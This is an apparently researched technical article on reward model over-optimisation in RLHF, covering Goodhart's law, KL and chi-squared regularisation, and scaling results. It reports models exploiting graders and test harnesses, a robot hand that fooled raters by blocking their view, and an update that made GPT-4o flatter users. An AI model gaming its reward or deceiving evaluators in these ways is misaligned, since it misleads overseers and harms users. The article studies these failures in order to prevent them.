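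Training also moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. The best policy under a KL penalty weights responses by exp(r/β), which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. In the length example with β = 1, each additional 50 words makes an answer about 20 times as probable, relative to the reference policy. Casper and colleagues likewise write that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go".

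Manheim and Garrabrant describe two further categories. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link that made the measure useful. For example, Gao and colleagues suggest that length might predict quality because informative answers are both longer and better, even though adding words does not improve an answer. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Lambert reports that models now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

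### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Even a reward model that predicts every label correctly can train a policy to behave in the wrong way if the labels do not reflect what developers want. Casper and colleagues note that reward models learn what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them. In one of their examples, researchers used human ratings of two-dimensional images to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object, because the raters could not see the difference. They also cite a study in which raters missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, even with unlimited time.

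Small biases in labels can have large effects on the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses a systematic shift in raters' judgements that the reward model learns, changing the reward gap between two responses by Δr. Under the ideal KL-penalised policy, this multiplies the odds between those responses by exp(Δr/β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient. A bias of 0.2 moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 55%, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by about 7. The effect in a real training run also depends on the reward model's capacity and the training algorithm.

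*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with a plainly inadequate reward, based on surface features of its answers. Every feature moved in the intended direction, and the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, but the true reward stayed close to zero. This resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak form of Goodhart's law, since the additional optimisation did not improve accuracy but did not clearly reduce it either.

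### Why low training error does not guarantee a good policy

Even an accurate reward model can be unsafe to optimise. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy with a large regret when the distribution shifts. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces.

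Suppose a reward model correctly scores every response to a prompt at 0.5, except for one bad response, which it scores at 1 when its true quality is 0. The starting policy writes the bad response once in a million times, so the mean squared error is one in a million and a test set would almost certainly not include the response. Maximizing the score with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.05, it makes up about 2% of responses. At β = 0.02, it makes up nearly all of them, and average quality falls from 0.5 to almost 0.

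An ordinary accuracy test weights each error by how common the response is in the test data, whereas optimisation gives much more weight to responses with high scores. There is some evidence that this difference matters in practice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research on reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. On validation tasks, these consistently beat versions that gave only an answer, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers trained policies against them. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, also notes that accuracy in ranking fixed examples is an imperfect guide to what happens after optimisation.

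Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage. They consider the difference between the objective as developers estimate it from a sample and the true objective, and split it into three parts. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of prompts and responses, and shrinks as developers add more. Clipping error arises when developers cap extreme probability ratios in order to stabilise the estimate of the KL penalty. Reward shift error comes from using the reward model on a new distribution, and satisfies

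reward shift error ≤ C × √(training error)

The training error is the mean squared difference between the reward model's scores and the true rewards on the reward model's training distribution. C is the root mean square, over that distribution, of the ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability in the training distribution. C is 1 if the two distributions are the same.

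For a policy that always writes the bad response in the previous example, C is 1,000 and the square root of the training error is 0.001. The limit is therefore 1, which equals the difference between the response's score and its true quality. Most cases are less extreme because the reward model's errors need not be concentrated on the responses the policy writes.

The limit also quickly becomes uninformative as the policy changes. C is at least exp(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the current policy from the training distribution, so it is at least 20 at 6 nats. If the square root of the training error is 0.05, the limit at 6 nats is at least 1, which covers the full range of rewards that Tang and colleagues assume, from 0 to 1. Developers also usually cannot calculate the training error, because comparisons do not reveal true rewards.

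The result is more useful as a guide to collecting data. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the policy. Developers can therefore check separately whether users' prompts differ from those in the preference data and whether the policy's responses have changed. Collecting more comparisons can reduce the training error, and comparing responses closer to the current policy's can reduce C. The analysis doesn't determine how many of each to collect.

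### Generalisation or measurement?

Lambert diagnoses over-optimisation differently: "It isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". Lambert contrasts it with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy does get better at earning high scores, including on validation data, but according to Lambert the score was never quite the right measure of user satisfaction.

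This describes the policy well, but Ackermann and colleagues are concerned with the reward model. A policy can generalise well to new prompts, earning high scores on all of them, because the reward model generalises badly to the policy's new responses. Some of Lambert's examples fit this account, such as policies that repeat rare tokens because of quirks in how the reward model learned. Lambert also says it is an open question which errors cause over-optimisation. The candidates Lambert lists include the reward model being unable to fit preferences and overfitting to its training data.

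Two kinds of experiment show that poor generalisation can cause over-optimisation by itself. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both labels the training data and scores the policy, so the labels cannot measure the wrong thing, yet the gold score still falls. Lambert describes an Anthropic experiment that split human preference data in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. Researchers trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score no longer came with gains in the second's. Both models were trained on the same kind of labels, so a flaw in those labels does not explain why their scores diverged.

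These experiments do not show how much over-optimisation comes from poor generalisation in practice. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want. The split-data experiment cannot detect this mismatch either, since both reward models would share it. *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a post on Lambert's blog Interconnects, criticises public research for relying on simulated reward models that are worse than those behind leading commercial systems.

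The best evidence for Lambert's view is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, which made the model flatter users and endorse almost anything they said. According to Lambert, the training reward included a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in offline tests, and users in trials preferred it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was off. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it. Because users liked the new model's responses, fresh ratings of them might well have rewarded the flattery again, and predicting such ratings more accurately would not have solved the problem.

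Both explanations are therefore right about some cases, and developers can test which applies to a particular training run. They could take pairs of responses from the policy late in training and collect both new labels under the original instructions and slower assessments by experts who check facts and consider the user's longer-term interests.

| Reward model and new labels | New labels and expert assessments | Likely problem |
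|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Agree | The reward model generalises badly |
| Agree | Disagree | The labels measure the wrong thing |
| Disagree | Disagree | Probably both |

In the length example, new comparisons of 300 and 350 words would expose the reward model's mistake. But if raters favoured the longer answer because it looked more thorough, the new labels would agree with the reward model, and only the expert assessments would reveal the problem. The usual test, asking ordinary raters whether they like the final policy, cannot distinguish these cases. Casper and colleagues point out that it relies on human approval for both training and evaluation, so the two tend to fail together.

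To separate noise from extrapolation, developers could also draw many responses from the starting policy, select those with the highest scores and have people label them again. If the reward model overrates these too, choosing high scores is selecting for noise, since the responses come from the distribution the model was fitted on. If it scores them accurately but overrates the late policy's responses with similar scores, extrapolation is the more likely cause.

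## How much over-optimisation occurs, and can it be predicted?

Before 2022, researchers had often seen over-optimisation but rarely measured it carefully. Gao and colleagues optimised against proxy reward models of different sizes, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and reinforcement learning in others, and recorded the score from their gold reward model as the policy moved away from its starting point. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. A short formula describes each curve, and the best-of-n formula correctly predicted results that the researchers had not yet collected.

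### How far best-of-n sampling moves a policy

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from how much the sampling changes each response's probability. Suppose a share u of the reference policy's responses score lower than a particular response. That response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the response's probability by n × u^(n−1). At n = 10, a response that beats nearly all others becomes almost 10 times as likely, while a median response becomes about 50 times less likely.

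The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winning responses. For these, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

The calculation assumes that the n draws all have different scores. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a prompt has just two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The paper also shows that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. The formula can be badly wrong for one-word answers, but for long answers δ is tiny. If δ is one in a billion, the error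 at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

### Two formulas for the gold score

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues took its square root, d = √KL, as their measure of how far the policy had moved. With the starting policy's average set to 0, they scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

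The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly further movement reduces it.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

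If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (invented values), the peak is at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Twelve samples achieve three-quarters of the highest possible gain. For any α and β, a quarter of the peak's KL divergence gives 75% of the peak's gold score. After the peak, the score declines slowly here, losing only 0.09 between 1,000 and 60,000 samples.

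For reinforcement learning, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It returns to its starting value at d = exp(2.5) = 12.2, or about 148 nats, and is negative after that.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, it still fit. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is a little weaker because they chose it after seeing the full curves, though a version fitted to the early part of a run extrapolated well to the rest. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right at the very start of training, where it gives an infinite slope. Versions without this defect either extrapolated worse or needed an additional constant.

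They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which is unfortunate because that is the score developers can see during training. To use the gold formulas, a developer would have to collect human judgements at several points early in a run, estimate α and β from them and calculate where the peak will be. Small errors in the estimates can shift the predicted peak a lot. If β in the last example is 0.35 instead of 0.4, the predicted peak moves from 20 nats to 41.

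### What changes the curve

The size of the reward model has a large and regular effect on over-optimisation. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, the best-of-n constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. Larger reward models therefore gave a later and higher peak, and the peak for one size could be estimated from the results for others.

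More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

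Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues compared a 6-billion-parameter policy with a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with better responses and, as expected, gained less from optimisation. But the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although the larger policy might have been expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. Since they compared only two sizes, they could easily have missed a trend.

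The researchers also tested the KL penalty, which they had set to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but left its gold score unchanged. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping an unpenalised run early. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also note that PPO's own limit on the size of each update slows the growth of KL divergence, and that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

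### Does a more accurate reward model over-optimise less?

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to over-optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Their best-of-n results weakly supported this. If it holds, developers might be able to predict over-optimisation from a reward model's accuracy on a test set.

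More recent evidence is less encouraging. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their scorers were language models that read two stories and judged which was better. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others only answered. A 32-billion-parameter scorer served as the gold model, and the proxies had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the proxies that reasoned agreed with the gold model on a fixed set of stories more often than the answer-only proxies did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with an answer-only proxy reached a higher peak score from the gold model.

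The decline can be large. In one run with a reasoning proxy, the policy's gold rating, on a scale like the one used for chess players, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same scorer, which had not been trained on the gold judge's preferences, scored higher, at 542. The policy trained with the answer-only proxy of the same size peaked at 961.

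These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning proxies with reinforcement learning and the others to imitate the correct verdicts. A limited follow-up with a different judge was also inconclusive overall. But the mismatch between test accuracy and policy quality appeared even though the same gold model both supplied the test labels and rated the policies.

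### How much can a given amount of data support?

Theory explains part of the curve's shape. High scores are rare among the reference policy's responses, and making rare responses common increases the KL divergence from that policy. If scores follow a normal distribution, responses z standard deviations above the mean have a probability of roughly exp(−z²/2), so making them typical requires a divergence of about z²/2 nats. A divergence of K nats can therefore raise the score by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

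*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this limit for any reward whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution allows. At a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.2, so best-of-n comes close to the limit. A better training algorithm cannot exceed it, and the reward can grow faster with KL divergence only if very high values are more common among the reference policy's responses.

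This limit keeps rising with K, so it cannot explain why the gold score stops improving. Mroueh shows that the proxy's errors, especially where it overestimates, reduce the possible gain in the gold score, but takes the proxy as given. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* instead asks how much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons, M. It uses a simplified model in which every possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to any one prompt. The gain in average gold reward then satisfies

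gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the limit on KL divergence. The proof has two halves, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

In this model, the reference policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its average reward is the overall mean. Moving towards high-reward responses increases the KL divergence, as described above, so the average reward of a policy with divergence K can exceed that mean by at most σ√(2K).

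The second half concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the best estimate of its reward is the overall mean. A policy can beat the mean only by choosing among the labelled responses that suit the prompt, and there are about 2pM of these on average. Even if it always chose the best of them, its average gain would be no more than the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(2pM)). The additional 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

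The logarithm makes the data limit grow very slowly. With p = 1, it is as follows:

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2M) | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.39σ |
| 100,000,000 | 19.1 | 6.18σ |

Increasing the data a hundredfold raises the limit by 21%, and doing so again raises it by another 15%. With 10,000 comparisons, a KL divergence beyond 9.9 nats cannot raise the limit. The paper therefore recommends increasing the KL budget in line with log M, because a smaller budget would miss possible gains and a larger one would risk over-optimisation. The limit also depends on p. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the limit is 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and 37% higher with a million.

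A policy can provably get reasonably close to these limits. The method uses the whole labelling budget to compare every pair in a small set of responses. With 10,000 comparisons, it covers 141 responses and reveals their complete ranking. When both budgets are large, the gain is at least about 70% of the upper limit.

The theory does not predict the decline after the peak. Its proof that the gains are achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected reward given the data. Optimising harder against this proxy eventually stops helping, but it never does harm. Real reward models also differ from the theory in a more favourable way, because they learn patterns that apply to unlabelled responses. In the theory, a label on one response gives no information about the reward of another unless the two have been compared.

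### Testing the data limit

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests whether real reward models follow the same curve anyway. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model. The researchers fitted proxies of three sizes to between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n at many values of n and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

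For the smallest proxy, four curves of the form a + b × f(M), with adjustable constants a and b, were fitted to the peaks of ten reward models. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The peak clearly grows far more slowly than the amount of data. The square root in the formula is less certain, since log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well. But for the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over all three alternatives.

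The researchers then added noise that changed about a third of the labels. R² fell to between 0.947 and 0.963, and log M now fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy. Replacing best-of-n with an estimate of the ideal KL-penalised policy, based on the same 8,192 responses, hardly changed the fits.

The design limits what developers can conclude. The researchers added data by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The benefit of more comparisons therefore includes the benefit of more varied prompts. The researchers also did not train any policies by reinforcement learning or use human labels. The results are good evidence that collecting more data of the same kind has rapidly diminishing returns, but they do not provide a KL budget for developers to copy.

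### Evidence from human raters

Stiennon and colleagues had already observed the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. The summaries improved at first, but with more optimisation labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

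The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries they printed had moved about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and an unhelpful roommate share many of these odd phrases and misspellings, and several end by begging for help. They still convey the gist of each post, which may be why the reward model scored them highly.

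The policies that Stiennon and colleagues recommended were much closer to the starting policy. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had moved 18 nats from it and the 6.7-billion-parameter one 14 nats, and labellers preferred the summaries of both to the human-written ones. Optimisation could therefore improve the summaries by a useful amount before it began to make them worse.

They also measured how often the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller about two summaries from the same policy.

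| Source of the summaries | Two labellers agree | Reward model and labeller agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised policy | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B supervised policy | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% |

The reward model's agreement with labellers was 7 to 9 percentage points lower on the optimised policy's summaries. Labellers also agreed with one another less often, so the summaries had probably become harder to tell apart. The 60.4% is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 5.9 points. At 14 nats, the reward model still seemed to predict a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller could, so its lower agreement may not be a sign of over-optimisation.

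The human results support the general shape that Gao and colleagues later found. They also agree with the 2026 experiments about data, since each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. But they cannot confirm the formulas, because Stiennon and colleagues tested relatively few policies on a single task and measured how often people preferred a policy's summaries to a fixed set of references, which is a percentage rather than a score.

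### Why KL divergence does not compare methods fairly

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score both rose and fell more slowly per nat with reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer because its gold score peaks later, or worse because it gains less per nat.

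KL divergence measures every change in the policy's probabilities, including changes that don't affect quality. Suppose the reference policy opens its answers in 1,000 equally likely ways, all equally good. A policy that always uses the same one of these openings has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. That is more than best-of-1,000 produces, yet the answers are no better or worse. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Best-of-n only reweights responses by their scores, so very little of its KL divergence comes from irrelevant changes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy step by step, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

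The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger gain in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that, at the same average reward, people rated summaries from the two methods about equally, although the PPO policy had moved further in KL divergence.

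KL divergence remains a good measure of progress within one method and set-up, where it gives smooth, repeatable curves. To compare two methods, it is better to use the same reward model for both and compare the gold score, or human preference rate, that each achieves at a given proxy score, as well as the highest that each achieves overall.

### What a gold reward model cannot show about people

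A gold model is least reliable as a substitute for people late in training, because the policy may then be writing responses unlike those in the gold model's training data. Raychev and colleagues make this point about their gold judge, which agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. People wrote all of those stories, so the figure does not measure how well the judge predicts people's opinions of stories from a heavily optimised policy. A fall in the gold score could therefore overstate or understate how much worse people would find the responses.

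In one example from Gao and colleagues' paper, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which is the right answer and had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and at n = 30,000, one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The experiment defines the best answer as the one with the highest gold score, so the pothole answer is the best of the three, although few people would agree. The example also shows that the gold score for a single prompt can go up and down several times, even though the curves, which are averages over many prompts, are smooth.

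*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing mean proxy and gold scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which have a larger effect on training. It compares the whole distributions of scores instead. Neither method shows how much the remaining errors would harm users. A drop of half a standard deviation in the gold score might mean that every answer is slightly too long, or that a few answers give dangerous medical advice.

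## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point help?

Reward models are usually fitted to responses from the starting policy or a similar one, so a policy that stays close to its starting point should keep to responses that the reward model scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the KL penalty. Whether it works depends on how closeness is measured, because a policy can be close to its starting point by one measure and still produce many responses that the reward model badly overrates.

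### The KL penalty on sampled responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, set out the usual way to apply the KL penalty to sampled responses. For each token that the policy writes, the program compares the token's probability under the policy and the reference policy and calculates

token reward = score − β log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

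The score is zero for every token except the last, which gets the reward model's score for the whole response.

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 under the reference. The logarithms of the policy-to-reference ratios are 1.61, 0 and −0.69, which add up to 0.92. At β = 0.1, the response loses 0.09 points. The third token adds a small bonus because the policy has made it less likely. The total for a single response can be negative, although the true divergence cannot be.

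With this penalty, a response's total reward falls as the policy makes the response more likely, even though its score is constant. This dependence adds the term −β E[grad log π] to the gradient, but that term is zero, so the program can treat the penalty as a constant when computing the gradient, just like the score.

### Early stopping and hard limits

Early stopping means ending training before the policy has moved too far from its starting point, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes indicators that developers can monitor to decide when to stop. Developers can't tell from the reward model's own score when over-optimisation begins, so they need other evidence, such as new human comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early.

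A hard limit sets a maximum KL divergence. Developers often approximate this limit by adjusting the penalty weight β during training to keep the divergence near a target. For an ideal policy, a limit and a penalty can give the same result, since each limit that restrains the policy corresponds to some value of β. But the right β depends on how large the reward model's mistakes are, which developers do not know.

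### One rare response with a high score

Suppose the starting policy writes a particular bad response one time in a million. The reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 20 and gives every other response 0. Training then multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(20/β), according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

| β | Probability of the bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% |
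| 1.3 | 83% |
| 1.6 | 21% |
| 2 | 2% |

The penalty is weak because KL divergence counts the logarithm of the change in probability. Making the response a million times as likely adds only log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At β = 1, the policy loses 13.8 points to the penalty and gains 20 in reward. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter policy had moved about 14 nats and wrote good summaries, so a similar distance can be harmless in one case and enough to replace every response with a bad one in another.

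Doubling β to 2 mostly solves the problem here, but it would fail if the mistaken score were 40. It also holds back real improvements. In the earlier example of two responses that scored 1 and 0, it cuts the better one's share from 73% to 62%.

A hard limit on divergence caps how often the policy gives the bad response, however large the scoring mistake. With a limit of 1 nat, the bad response can make up at most 9.5% of the policy's output, whether its score is 20 or 2,000. That is still a lot for such a small divergence, and at 5 nats the maximum is 41%.

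### What clipping the penalty trades away

A few sampled responses with extreme probability ratios can make the estimated KL penalty very noisy, so developers often clip the log ratio, replacing any value above a threshold τ with τ and any value below −τ with −τ. Tang and colleagues show that their upper bound on the sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so a lower threshold reduces the noise. But clipping changes the objective by up to β times the average amount cut off, and more samples do not remove this error.

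They recommend choosing τ so that the share of clipped samples is

2 × (√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK))

where n is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses per prompt and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each and δ = 5%, the rule clips about 14% of samples. For 100,000 prompts it clips 1.4%, because the estimate is less noisy to begin with.

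Clipping removes the part of the penalty that matters most for rare responses. In the previous example, with β = 2 and τ = 5, the penalty on the bad response is now at most 2 × 5 = 10 points. The response still earns 20, so the best policy under the clipped objective produces it more than 99% of the time, instead of 2%. Tang and colleagues' rule might not prevent this, because it sets τ from a batch of current responses, and early in training the batch would almost never include the bad one. Their analysis is theoretical and covers the error in evaluating a policy, not what happens when training exploits the clipped penalty.

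### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues generalise the problem of rare responses with high scores. They write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. They prove that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

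The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of a score above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^−t.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
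| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain from ever rarer and more extreme responses while barely diverging from its starting point, but with the light tail, extreme scores are so rare that the divergence stays near 10 nats.

If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence also has almost the same average quality as the starting policy. Its huge average score then reflects error alone, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow, so true quality could still improve. They are more pessimistic about a cap on KL divergence, since making the errors more extreme can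 then raise the average score with less divergence than improving ordinary responses would.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's average quality without limit. This can fail if the error depends on quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses (those within 1 point of the average), where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, but a score above 6 is over 100,000 times as likely to come from a middling response with a large positive error as from an excellent response, so selecting the highest scores mostly yields middling responses.

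To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. They therefore suspect that the over-optimisation Gao and colleagues observed came from errors related to quality. A KL penalty does not guarantee good results in that case either.

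### Chi-squared regularisation

Chi-squared divergence counts the change in a response's probability itself, where KL divergence counts its logarithm:

χ² = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

The average is over the trained policy's responses. If the bad response in the earlier example rises from one in a million to 2%, its probability has grown 20,000-fold. This adds about 0.2 (0.02 × log(20,000)) to the KL divergence, but 400 (0.02 × 20,000) to the chi-squared divergence.

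Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set the penalty to β times half of this divergence. The best policy can then multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the scores, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty. At β = 1, the bad response would make up about 21 in a million responses instead of 99.8%.

Chi-squared divergence is also closely connected to the reward model's accuracy through Tang and colleagues' limit on the reward shift error. The limit multiplies the training error by a factor C, which equals √(1 + χ²), so penalising χ² directly restrains C. C can still be large when the KL divergence is small. For example, a policy that gives the bad response 9.5% of the time has a KL divergence of only 1 nat from the starting policy, but its C is 95.

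Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a prompt that has four responses. With their n set to 1,000, the starting policy gives response A half the time, B and C 0.05% each, and D the rest of the time. A is worth 0.5, B is worth 1, and C and D are worth 0. The preference data may well contain neither B nor C, so the reward model can easily confuse them and give C the score of 1. At β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty then gives C 96% of the time, for an average quality of 0.02. Under Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds chi-squared and KL divergence, the policy gives A 99% of the time, for an average quality of 0.50.

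A stronger KL penalty also works fairly well in this instance. At β = 0.15, the best policy under this penalty gives A 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues prove that no β works well in a harder version of the problem, because every value either makes the policy rely too much on the reward model or keeps it too close to its starting point.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach chi-squared divergence by another route. They assume that the reward model's scores and true rewards have a correlation of r on the starting policy's responses, and prove that

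true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the starting policy. If r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a score gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17, but a score gain of 0.7 doesn't guarantee any true gain. *Correlated Proxies* derives a penalty from this result, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on it, notes that a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. The recommended strength is √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the scores, which is 0.8 at r = 0.6 and 0.44 at r = 0.9. Developers can only estimate r, since they don't know the true rewards.

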